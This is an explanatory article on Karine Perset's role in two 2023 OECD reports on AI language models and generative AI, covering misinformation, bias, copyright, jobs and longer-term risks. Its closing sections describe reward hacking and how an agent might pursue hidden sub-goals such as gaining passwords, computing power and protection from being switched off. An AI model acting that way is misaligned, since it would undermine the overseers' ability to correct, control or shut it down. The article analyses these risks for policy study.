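# Karine Perset and the OECD's 2023 reports on AI language models and generative AI

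## What are the two reports, and what part did Karine Perset play in them?

Karine Perset is a Franco-American official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries that gathers evidence and sets non-binding policy standards. In 2023 she headed its AI Unit and helped write two reports for governments on new AI systems that produce text and the policy problems they raised. The OECD published *AI language models* (2023) on 13 April. *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* (Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, 2023) followed on 18 September and also covered systems that make images, sound and video.

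A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. People can use it to answer questions, translate, summarise or write software. Most of the public first encountered one through ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Generative AI is a broader term for AI that creates new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt. Language models are one form of generative AI, so the two reports overlap considerably.

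The April report organises its policy chapter around the ten OECD AI Principles, which are not legally binding. Governments adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five set out values for AI, which should benefit people and the planet, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust, secure and safe, and have people who are accountable for how it works. The other five are recommendations to governments, which should invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem (the data, computing power and tools that developers need), create an enabling policy environment, build skills and prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally.

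### Perset's position

According to *Karine Perset*, her OECD speaker biography for a ministerial meeting on digital policy, Perset headed the AI Unit in the Division for Digital Economy Policy. She also ran the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which tracks national AI policies, and the OECD's network of outside AI experts. Earlier, she advised the committee through which governments take part in ICANN, which co-ordinates the internet's domain names, and was counsellor to the OECD's director for science, technology and industry.

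The OECD's profile of her, *Karine Perset*, gives her title as deputy head of its Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026, according to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*. Two other profiles of Perset are out of date. SCAI's *Karine Perset*, a contributor profile from April 2025, lists her as acting head, and the GRI Institute's *Karine Perset* lists her as head.

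### How the OECD made the April report

The April report names no individual author, and catalogues such as EconPapers credit the OECD alone. The division of labour appears only in the acknowledgements, which describe a collective effort co-ordinated by the AI Unit. Andras Hlacs, Sharon Ho and Laura Galindo did the research, interviews, stock-taking and drafting, while Perset and Luis Aranda did the analysis and writing. The first three may have assembled the country survey and a draft, which Perset and Aranda then turned into an argument about policy, but the acknowledgements do not go into that detail, and nobody outside the team can tell which sentences Perset wrote.

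Seven of the 21 people the team interviewed came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, among them Margaret Mitchell and Thomas Wolf. Four came from the European Language Grid, a catalogue of European language technology, and three from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, the speech-recognition company Nuance and a European standards committee had one each. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Laura Weidinger, one of the DeepMind interviewees, was lead author on a 2021 paper that sorted the risks of language models into six areas, and the OECD reproduces that scheme at the start of its policy chapter.

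Fifteen people, including one of the Hugging Face interviewees, gave comments or written contributions. Ten were public officials from Brazil, Israel, Japan, Korea, Latvia, Mexico, Norway, Spain and the United States. The group also included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, best known outside the field for arguing that people may lose control of very capable AI.

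The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, consulted government delegates in the Working Party on AI Governance as it prepared the paper. The working party's parent body, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, approved and declassified the paper on 10 March 2023 by written procedure, meaning by correspondence rather than at a meeting.

The April report covers events that happened after its approval on 10 March. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, yet in the executive summary the OECD credits it with human-level performance on several standardised tests. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published its open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. The report mentions the letter in one sentence, with no comment for or against. The bibliography includes several web pages that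 the team consulted on 5 April, eight days before publication.

So the staff kept revising for almost four weeks after the committee's approval on 10 March. Some of this was routine checking of links, but the passages on GPT-4 and the pause letter are substantive, and the earlier approval is not evidence that the committee endorsed them. The Secretariat was consulting delegates, so they may well have seen the additions, but the published record does not show whether they did.

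Late revision also left minor errors. The first chapter gives 2021 as the year the Beijing Academy of AI announced its Wu Dao model, but a box in the second chapter gives 2022. A sentence about the energy savings of one Google model appears twice in a row in slightly different words. These errors suggest that the OECD was updating an older draft in a hurry.

### What the April report contains

The report's first chapter is mostly a survey of what governments were doing to support computing in their own languages. It has entries for seventeen OECD countries and eight partner economies, but none for the United States, home to most of the companies discussed in later chapters. Denmark had committed EUR 4 million to a Danish language resource. Israel was putting USD 55 million into infrastructure for Hebrew and Arabic, and Spain planned to invest EUR 1.1 billion by early 2026 in a "New Language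 Economy" that covered Catalan, Galician and Basque as well as Spanish. Most of these programmes responded to a worry that AI would work well in English and badly in other languages. According to the OECD, English made up 38% of the language resources on Hugging Face.

The emphasis may reflect when the project began. The document's reference number includes the year 2022, so work was probably under way before ChatGPT got heads of government discussing language models. In early 2022, a paper on language technology for a committee of digital-policy officials would naturally have been about translation, speech recognition and small languages.

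The second chapter is technical and covers the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have used since. Earlier networks read text one word at a time, while a transformer processes the words of a passage in parallel. It keeps track of each word's position and uses a mechanism called attention to work out which other words matter for interpreting it. Parallel processing cut training time, which let developers build far larger models. They usually measured size in parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts as it learns. The OECD cautioned that larger models are not always better. One of its examples is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and reportedly outperformed the same laboratory's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Performance also depends on how much data and computing power a developer uses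 in training.

To organise this material the team used the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, a questionnaire that the organisation had published in February 2022 and that Perset's OECD profile lists among her documents. It sorts the facts about an AI system under five dimensions. An annex works through GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020:

| Dimension | What the framework asks about | Some of the OECD's answers for GPT-3 |
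|---|---|---|
| People and planet | Users, people affected, rights, well-being | Amateur users; effects on workers and consumers; potential to displace workers still "TBD" |
| Economic context | Sector, business function, scale of use | Information and communication; any business function; narrow deployment |
| Data and input | Origin, rights, quality and scale of the data | Very large and noisy; text and code from the internet, mostly English |
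| AI model | Type of model, ownership, way of learning | Statistical; proprietary; learns from data, with some human-encoded knowledge |
| Task and output | Tasks, autonomy, evaluation | Interaction support and other tasks; low autonomy; evaluation methods "TBD" |

The exercise gives a non-specialist a decent checklist, but some of the answers are doubtful. The OECD classes GPT-3 as "deterministic", although the model normally generates each word by sampling from a range of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In the annex, the OECD also describes GPT-3 as evolving through passive interaction while in use, but its parameters stay fixed unless OpenAI trains it again. The OECD answers "N/A" to the question of whether personal data are anonymised, though it warns in the policy chapter that language models may leak private information from their training data.

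Part of the difficulty comes from the framework itself, which the OECD acknowledges it designed mainly for AI systems in a particular application, such as a program that screens loan requests. Such a program has a sector, a set of users and a purpose, but GPT-3 had no single sector, set of users or purpose, so "any" is about the best available answer for its business function.

The third chapter, on policy, goes through the ten Principles in order. Each has short passages with their own headings, often a paragraph long, that describe a problem and sometimes suggest a remedy. Disinformation, bias and privacy come under human-centred values and fairness. Cyberattacks and the difficulty of constraining models come under robustness, security and safety. Jobs come under the ninth Principle.

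The discussion of environmental impact, under the first Principle, is typical of how the chapter handles evidence. The OECD cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one large transformer released 284,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. It also cites David Patterson and colleagues, who put the true figure 88 times lower, at a little over 3,000 kilograms. The OECD doesn't say which estimate is right, but calls for standard methods of measurement. That is reasonable given the size of the gap, though it offers little help to officials who need a figure this year.

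Following the Principles had one clear advantage, which was that governments had already agreed to them, so every problem was tied to an existing commitment. The disadvantage is that related topics end up in separate sections. The passage on models that cannot be constrained is under safety, the one on whether models should be allowed to act by themselves is under accountability, and the call for forecasting research is under investment. Intellectual property, which the executive summary raises, has no heading of its own in the chapter.

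### The September report

In May 2023, between the two publications, the Group of Seven (G7) asked the OECD to contribute to its new Hiroshima process on AI. On 31 May Perset's Observatory and the OECD's foresight unit held an online meeting, which the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023) summarises. Russell co-chaired it with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry, and fourteen other experts took part. They discussed whether governments should control the release of powerful models, how to experiment with regulation, and how to compare the abilities of AI with those of people. Some wanted mandatory risk evaluations before release, while others warned regulators against "panic" and broad new laws. It is hard to tell how much the September report drew on the discussion.

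That report is 39 pages long and was the first in a new series, the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. Unlike the April report, it has named authors: Philippe Lorenz, Perset and Jamie Berryhill. Berryhill was one of the April report's internal reviewers. Perset is the only person the OECD credits with writing both reports.

The September report is also arranged differently. The OECD's web summary lists five subjects: the speed of development and adoption, the quality and accessibility of information, intellectual property, labour markets, and the longer-term future of the technology. Ministers were already getting questions on these topics, and a reader with one of those questions can go straight to the answer. Intellectual property and the long term, which the April report had scattered or passed over quickly, are treated separately. The purpose stated in the summary, to "inspire deeper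 consideration" of the policy implications, is modest and fits the word "initial" in the report's title.

### How far each report speaks for governments

The OECD series that includes the April report contains policy reports, which an OECD committee has officially declassified, and occasional working papers, which are "meant to share early knowledge". This description comes from the OECD and is reproduced by the EC Library, the European Commission's library service. By this description, the April report is a policy report, since the committee's approval is on record. On its website, however, the OECD still labelled it a "working paper" in July 2024 and had changed the label to "policy paper" by May 2026.

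Declassification is a fairly weak form of assent. Member governments, acting through a committee, allow a document to be published, but they do not adopt its contents as they adopted the Principles in 2019. No government took on an obligation by approving the April report.

The OECD website labels the September report a "working paper", in a series that the OECD says includes both kinds. The OECD states that its Economics Department's working papers express their authors' views, not necessarily those of the organisation or its member governments. The same is probably true of the September report, which has three named authors. But the label doesn't prove that no committee reviewed it, because the April report was also labelled a working paper for a time, even though it had been approved.

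The April report is best quoted as analysis by OECD staff that governments cleared for release, and the September report as analysis by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill. Neither represents the position of Japan or the United States, although officials from both countries contributed to the April report.

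## What do the reports say about misinformation, bias, intellectual property and jobs, and has it held up?

The OECD took six risk areas from Weidinger's 2021 paper: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, meaning leaks of sensitive information; misinformation harms; malicious uses; harms from people trusting a model too much or treating it as human; and automation, access and environmental harms. Misinformation, bias and jobs all fit into these areas, but the OECD's version of the list doesn't include intellectual property, which may be one reason the April report has so little on the subject.

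### Misinformation

The OECD uses "disinformation" for untrue content made to deceive, and "misinformation" for false or misleading content without intent to harm. Language models can produce disinformation, as when a propagandist has one write a hundred fake news articles, and misinformation, as when one "hallucinates", or invents, a court case in reply to an honest question. The executive summary puts both under one heading about manipulating opinion, although the remedies differ. Developers can reduce hallucination by making models more accurate, but a better model is, if anything, more useful to a propagandist.

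The April report's main claim is that AI could enable deception on a scale that fact-checking, media literacy and detection tools would struggle to address, partly because readers may be unable to tell AI text from human text. The OECD cites no experiment for this, only an OECD note that defines the terms and two web pages about EU-funded research projects. In April 2023, the claim was a fairly reasonable forecast.

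The two EU projects are there to show that language models can also help detect falsehoods. Fandango built tools for journalists and fact-checkers that looked for semantic features typical of fake news. A propagandist could presumably tell a language model to avoid those features. GoodNews is an odd example, because it analysed how stories spread through social networks rather than how they were worded. False stories on Facebook, for instance, tended to get far more shares than likes, and GoodNews turned such patterns into a credibility score. That score doesn't depend on who or what wrote the story, so language models should undermine it less, but it only works once people have started sharing the story.

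The April report recommends little to governments here. The OECD called for new solutions and mentioned talks with other intergovernmental organisations about a possible "Global Challenge on Digital Trust", which would encourage people around the world to propose some. The September report has more specific remedies. Griffiths's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *OECD paper on initial policy considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, lists larger models, models that give their sources, watermarks on AI output and AI systems that detect synthetic content. Larger models could help only with honest errors, if at all. Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill write that such measures are "widely expected to be insufficient".

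The claim that people can't recognise AI text has held up well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a model, and then pick the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

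People who fail to notice that a machine made a false claim don't necessarily believe it, though. The OECD later studied belief with its Truth Quest survey, an online game in which people judge whether claims are true. According to the OECD's *Dis/misinformation hub*, 40,765 people in 21 countries completed it and judged 60% of the content correctly. Their confidence in their ability did not correlate with their scores, and they found true claims harder to identify than false or misleading ones. Lesher (2024) adds in a slide presentation, *OECD Truth Quest Survey*, that the team also examined whether a claim's origin, or a label marking it as AI-generated, affects people's answers. The OECD has since used the scores for a standing indicator of how well adults identify disinformation made with generative AI.

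These results partly support the OECD's doubts about media literacy, since the people who most need training may not think they need it. They also suggest a danger the 2023 reports don't discuss. If people already struggle to recognise true claims, lessons that only teach suspicion could make them worse at it.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), provides newer evidence on manipulating opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The OECD feared this combination, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a propagandist has to get people's attention first. False stories were plentiful before ChatGPT, and making them easier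 to write doesn't by itself get more people to read or believe them. The OECD was right about detection, but the damage to democracies is much harder to measure and could be smaller than the April report implies.

### Bias

The basic claim in both reports is that language models reproduce stereotypes and discrimination from their training data, which often reflect dominant social groups. The OECD recommends more balanced datasets and checks before release. It also lists six sources of bias:

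| Type of bias | The OECD's explanation |
|---|---|
| Historical | Patterns in past data and in society |
| Representation | Missing variables or samples that are too small |
| Measurement | Including or leaving out the wrong variables |
| Methodological and evaluation | Errors in using evaluation metrics |
| Monitoring | Misreading a system's outputs while it is in use |
| Feedback loops | Popular items get recommended more, and so become more popular |

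The OECD took this list from its earlier paper on managing AI risks in general, and some items fit other kinds of AI better than language models. The feedback loop on the list is that of a system that recommends products or videos. Missing variables are a familiar problem in a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay, but it is less clear what a missing variable would be in a model that learns from billions of sentences.

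The auditing methods also suit some uses of language models better than others. The OECD lists human evaluators, checks that the data are representative, and metrics such as "equalised odds". A program that screens job applicants meets equalised odds if it accepts the same share of each group's suitable candidates and the same share of each group's unsuitable ones. An auditor needs a right answer for every case to calculate this, but many requests to a chatbot, such as for a story about a doctor, have no right answer.

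Another method in the April report is "red-teaming" with a second model, which DeepMind researchers had tried in 2022. One model writes a large number of test questions, and the researchers look for harmful answers from the model under test. The OECD describes this as resolving biases, though the tests only find them. It sensibly warns that the model writing the questions may also be biased, which could cause the tests to miss some of the other model's biases.

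The weakest sentence in the passage is about size. According to the OECD, models with more parameters are generally less exposed to "omitted-variable bias", although they may use more energy and raise more privacy concerns. The source is a 2020 blog post by M. Goel on the bias-variance trade-off, which is a different idea. In statistics, the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

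expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means the error that remains on average because a model is too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance is the error from fitting the chance features of one set of data too closely. In the textbook account, adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance.

Omitted-variable bias arises when a researcher leaves out a cause that is related to one already in the model. Suppose that pay depends on schooling and on parents' wealth, but the researcher has no data on wealth. If schooling has a true effect of β, wealth has an effect of γ, and each extra year of schooling goes with δ more parental wealth, the researcher's estimate for schooling will tend towards β + γδ. The γδ term is part of the effect of wealth, wrongly counted as an effect of schooling. Adding parameters doesn't solve this, because the data on wealth are still missing.

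Neither idea is about social discrimination. A model with low statistical bias reproduces the patterns in its training text more faithfully. If most of that text refers to nurses as "she", a model that fits it more closely will write "she" more consistently. A larger model may well do better on a fairness test for other reasons, such as more careful training after the first stage, but the blog post doesn't show that. An official reading the April report could easily conclude that bigger models are fairer, but nothing in the passage supports that.

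The OECD's web summary of the September report adds that discriminatory content persists through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as well as through biases already in the system. RLHF helped turn language models into usable assistants. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well with it. The summary doesn't explain how RLHF lets discriminatory content persist, but the likely reason is that raters have their own views and blind spots, and the model isn't scored lower for stereotypes they don't notice.

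In the same report, Griffiths lists fine-tuning with human feedback among the remedies for bias. The two statements are compatible, because raters can teach a model to refuse a racist joke and still miss subtler patterns of bias.

Later research found much the same thing. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues (2025) studied eight models that had been trained to follow human values. The models could pass tests that asked about prejudice directly. But when the researchers used a method from psychology and asked them to pair words with social groups, the models reproduced many familiar stereotypes, including links between race and criminality and between gender and science. Developers may have improved on this since, but the experiment shows why an audit that only asks direct questions can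 make a model seem safer than it is. On bias, the general warnings in both reports have held up better than the April report's technical explanation.

### Intellectual property

In the executive summary of its April report, the OECD notes that training data may include material covered by intellectual property claims and that models can then produce "rights-infringing information". It cites no law or case and makes no recommendation on the subject. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images had already sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, over intellectual property early in 2023.

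The September report's section on intellectual property covers two questions: whether developers infringe copyright when they train on protected work without permission, and who, if anyone, owns what a model produces. On the first question, the OECD relies on a May 2020 paper by the secretariat of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. The secretariat asked whether unauthorised use of copyrighted data is an infringement and, if so, whether the law should make an exception for machine learning. The OECD repeats the secretariat's questions without answering them. That was defensible in 2023, when courts had barely begun to consider generative AI.

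*Risks and Unknowns*, an undated OECD web page on generative AI, predicted that the American lawsuits would set precedents for the whole industry. The early rulings did not settle whether training on copyrighted works is legal. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. He also held that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a central library, and the company later agreed to pay USD 1.5 billion to settle the case. That same week another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the plaintiffs had failed to show that the company's models harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

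European courts have disagreed over whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty's pictures and so was not itself an "infringing copy". A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the cases involved different laws and different kinds of model, but that would do little to reassure a developer working in both countries.

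The OECD returned to the subject in early 2025 with a paper on scraping, the use of software to collect content from websites in bulk. *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data* describes the techniques, the parties involved and legal responses around the world, and ends with "preliminary considerations" for policy makers. At the time, dozens of American lawsuits included intellectual property claims over scraped data, according to the National Law Review's *OECD Report on Data Scraping and AI* (2025). In a post on its AI website, the OECD says that many of the disputes involve developers who neither ask for consent nor pay. It adds that scraping has benefits, such as better research on opioid deaths. The focus on scraping is more useful than the 2023 reports' approach because it draws attention to how developers get the data as well as what they do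 with it, a distinction that was decisive in the *Bartz* ruling.

In 2023 the OECD wrote that most jurisdictions agreed that nobody could copyright a work that AI had made autonomously. It suggested that the rights might go to someone else, such as the system's programmer, and that legal systems would eventually have to recognise AI-generated works. The first claim has held up, at least in the United States. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture in a copyright application. The US Copyright Office had concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, though people can own what they add or arrange themselves.

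So the programmer doesn't get the rights by default, and the work may belong to nobody. The OECD summary barely mentions that possibility. A legal system can work with leaving such works unowned, though film studios and software companies may dislike it.

### Jobs

In its April report, the OECD expected language models to affect transcription and translation, but also reported concern about high-wage workers such as programmers, whom earlier waves of automation had mostly spared. Its evidence was a list of code-writing tools, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and DeepMind's AlphaCode. The list showed what the technology could do but not how employers would use it. The OECD wrote that governments should teach people to use language models and support lifelong learning and talks between employers and workers. In the executive summary it went further and said that policy makers would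 have to "experiment with new social models", but did not name any.

In its web summary of the September report, the OECD wrote that about 27% of employment was in the occupations most at risk of automation "from AI". The figure comes from the organisation's annual review of labour markets, the *Employment Outlook 2023*. There, the OECD (2023) put 27% of jobs in high-risk occupations "when considering all automation technologies including AI", which also covers industrial robots and ordinary software.

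The difference matters because AI and automation in general threaten different workers. The OECD's *Job markets remain tight though inflation is hitting real wages* (2023), a press release for the *Outlook*, says low- and middle-skilled jobs are most at risk, including jobs in construction, farming, fishing and forestry. High-skill occupations were least at risk, although they had been more exposed to recent progress in AI. The 27% therefore mostly excludes the programmers in the April report. In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, the *Outlook* chapter on employment, Green (2023) states that advances in AI account for only a small part of automation.

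The figure is not a forecast of job losses either, because an occupation at highest risk can still employ as many people as before. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an occupation was at highest risk if it used more than 25 of 100 skills and abilities that experts thought easy to automate. The *Outlook* (OECD, 2023) compared countries using employment data from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

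The OECD summary also says that a significant share of workers feared losing their jobs to AI within ten years. Press reports put the share at three in five, while the *Outlook*'s introduction, *Artificial intelligence and the labour market* (Broecke, 2023), says that about 20% were very or extremely worried. The higher figure presumably includes people who were only slightly worried. Both figures come from a survey in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, which the OECD also carried out before ChatGPT appeared.

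Green explains the mechanism better. AI can replace workers in some tasks (displacement), lower costs so that demand rises for the remaining work (productivity), and create new tasks that need people (reinstatement). In a warehouse, for example, shelves that move automatically may replace some of the workers who fetch goods. If prices then fall and orders rise, the firm may need more packers, and somebody has to maintain the shelves. We can't predict from theory alone which effect will dominate. The studies available in 2023 found no significant fall in total employment, but few firms were using AI, and most of the data predated generative AI. Firms also preferred to reduce staff by not replacing people who left. Green therefore expected that any job losses might take time to appear.

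By 2025 there were signs of this among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records up to July 2025 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes at the firms that employed them. Among software developers of that age, it was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall. These findings fit the concern about programmers in the April report and Green's account of firms that cut back on hiring before they dismiss anyone.

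Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found nothing comparable in Denmark. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records and detected no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. But Denmark's labour market is different, and the Danish records end earlier, before AI agents could do much programming by themselves. The American fall could also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The OECD picked the right occupation to worry about, but the 2025 evidence doesn't show the broad disruption that a figure like 27% suggests.

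The April report also describes the AI industry's existing "ghost workers", who clean and label data or judge a model's answers and are often underpaid and on precarious terms. Supply chains are so complicated that even well-meaning companies may not know how much of this work goes into their products. *Generative AI and Labor* (2024), a primer from the American research institute Data & Society, goes further, arguing that AI developers often depend on exploiting legal grey areas, for instance by getting around labour laws in the countries to which they outsource data work. The OECD's remedy is worker consultation, which offers much less to someone labelling data for a subcontractor on another continent than to someone employed by the company making the decisions.

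## What do the reports say about longer-term risks, and where did those passages come from?

### The October 2022 workshop

On 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the OECD held a closed workshop on future risks from AI. Perset and Duncan Cass-Beggs, then head of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, outlined the organisation's work to eleven outside experts. Perset's unit was developing common ways to assess AI risks and monitor incidents. Cass-Beggs's unit had a project on global existential risks, those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The experts included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Anthony Aguirre came from the Future of Life Institute, which published its pause letter five months later.

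According to the OECD's notes of the discussion, participants agreed that AI could produce critical and potentially existential risks, and that these deserved governments' attention. They thought both narrow and general systems could pose such risks. They expected many of the risks to grow steadily as AI became more capable and more widely used, and saw this as a reason to act early.

Participants agreed that governments should pay attention to the risks, but their agreement didn't extend to how likely a catastrophe was. One takeaway was that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are". The guest list is also relevant to this agreement because several participants worked at institutes that study catastrophic risks, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The OECD called the workshop an initial scoping discussion and said it would seek broader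 input later.

### What carried over into the April report

Perset and her co-writer Luis Aranda both attended the workshop. Several passages in the OECD report closely match the notes:

| Subject | Workshop notes | April report |
|---|---|---|
| Models that act | Systems with internet access could become "active" agents that work for people | Should models act directly, or remain "passive question-answering systems"? |
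| Over-reliance | People tend to trust AI recommendations, even in critical decisions, but other AI systems could help them check the answers | The same warning and the same remedy |
| Market concentration | If models keep needing more data and computing power, a few large companies "would" continue to dominate | The same argument, with "could" instead of "would" |
| AI-made training data | AI output could harm the online "commons" and start a "vicious cycle" | Nearly identical wording |
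| Human-labelled data | Some developers are trying to teach AI "unaligned physics" instead | The same phrase and the same example of a car crash |
| Pace of progress | Breakthroughs in hardware and software have changed the course of AI unexpectedly | Such breakthroughs could do so in future |

The worry about programmers losing their jobs also appears in the notes. The OECD cites no source for any of these passages in the April report, so readers had no way of knowing about the connection.

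"Unaligned physics" is the clearest sign of copying, because it isn't a standard term. It refers to the idea that a model that understood momentum and impact could work out why someone was injured in a crash without a person labeling the example. "Unaligned" normally describes AI whose goals differ from those of the people using it, which makes little sense for physics. The phrase may be a note-taker's uncorrected mistake.

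The overlap suggests that workshop participants may have influenced the April report. None of the report's interviewees came from OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies had someone at the workshop. It is impossible to tell how much any one participant contributed, because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard but not reveal who said it. OECD staff presumably wrote the notes as well, so the shared wording could be theirs.

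### The vicious cycle

The argument about AI-generated data is easier to test than most of the others. In both documents, the OECD uses translation as its example: poor machine translations end up online, developers train new systems on them, and those systems translate even worse.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model on the output of an earlier one, then repeated the process. Quality fell over the generations, and rare material disappeared first.

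But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that a lot depends on whether developers keep the original human data. In the simplest case they analysed, a linear regression, replacing all the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If developers add the new data to the old instead, the error never exceeds the first generation's by more than a factor of

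1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The internet is closer to the second case, since human text doesn't vanish when AI text appears. Developers can also filter the data they use, so the vicious cycle is a real possibility but one they have ways to avoid. The OECD notes in the April report, just before its warning, that synthetic data can help with situations that are hard to observe in real life. This is compatible with the warning, because carefully chosen synthetic data can be useful even if indiscriminate scraping is harmful.

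### What the April report left out

The April report's chapters don't use the word "existential". They also don't discuss weapons, critical infrastructure or reward hacking, all of which came up at the workshop. Participants worried about AI in cyber weapons, people delegating life-or-death decisions to systems they couldn't interpret, and unreliable AI in chemical or nuclear plants. The closest the report comes to these concerns is a passage on criminals using language models to write malicious software and scams.

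Some changes are smaller. Participants suggested that the OECD help shape standards for governments' own use of AI in critical activities. A similar sentence in the April report refers to the development and use of language models generally. The notes also describe governments and corporations using AI to erode people's autonomy through profiling, manipulation and censorship. In the April report, this became a remark that language models can facilitate "both legitimate and illegitimate surveillance and censorship".

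The published documents don't explain the omissions. Nuclear plants have little to do with language models, but reward hacking is relevant to them. It occurs when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a program that earns points in a racing game could drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finish the race. Developers were already training chatbots with rewards, as the OECD explains in its description of ChatGPT. Workshop participants had also argued for taking reward hacking seriously, because they saw such failures in narrow systems as small-scale versions of the problems that worried artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety researchers.

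### AGI and models that act

The April report covers AGI in a three-paragraph box. The OECD defines AGI as a system that would transfer learning between different mental tasks, as people do, and could make judgements, invent things, react to the unexpected and perceive both the world and itself. The OECD cites Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could be an early and incomplete version of such a system, but adds that models like it still made up facts and misunderstood new contexts.

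The OECD reports that experts want discussions to be "realistic in terms of time scales". It says they agree that AGI might arrive "perhaps sometime during the 21st century" and would greatly amplify the opportunities and risks of existing AI. The box's sources include a 2019 OECD publication, so this estimate may be older than the models described beside it.

The workshop notes were more specific about how AGI might come about. Experts expected an important milestone when developers combined large general-purpose models with reinforcement learning and let them interact directly with the world, for example through the internet. Such systems could edit documents and send them to the right people, but they might also do things their users did not intend.

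Based on this forecast, the OECD asked in its April report whether powerful models should be able to send emails, make purchases and post on social media by themselves, and said that "guardrails may be called for". It didn't specify the guardrails or which actions should need a person's approval.

The question sensibly appears under accountability. A user can reject a chatbot's bad advice, but if an agent buys the wrong thing, the money is gone before anyone checks, and the user, the developer and the shop may all blame one another. But the OECD's description of models as passive was already going out of date. Three weeks before publication, OpenAI had announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services, including grocery shopping.

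### The September report's reasoning

Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill went considerably further in the September report. The OECD's web summary and its page on risks and unknowns give a shorter version of the argument.

It starts with emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not design or foresee. One example is greater agency. The summary doesn't define agency, but *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that tend to make a system more agentic: it works out for itself how to do a task, affects the world without a person in between, pursues a goal, and plans far ahead.

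The next risks are power-seeking and hidden sub-goals. A sub-goal is something a system pursues because it helps with its main objective. If a company tells an agent to keep a website running, more passwords, more computing power and protection from being switched off would all help the agent do that, although nobody asked for them. They would also help with almost any other objective, so many safety researchers expect capable systems with very different goals to seek power. A sub-goal is hidden if the company can't see that the agent is pursuing it.

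The last step is harm to society. The OECD warns of "systemic, delayed harms" and of "collective disempowerment", in which people slowly lose the power to make decisions. Both phrases probably come from a paper Chan and colleagues published a few months earlier.

These steps don't depend on one another as much as the order suggests. People could lose power without any AI seeking it, by handing over one decision after another because the system is cheaper or usually right. The OECD describes something like this elsewhere in its summary, where present problems with jobs, information and surveillance "mature into" disempowerment if governments don't address them. It also warns of long-term harm from dependence on AI, which extends the April report's point about over-reliance. A government that doubts AI would seek power would still have reason to worry about people losing it in this way.

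The summary's evidence for increased agency is a picture from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 25 characters living in a small virtual town. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and others spread invitations and turned up. Nobody had scripted those steps, so this is a fair example of emergent behaviour, but it is hardly evidence of power-seeking.

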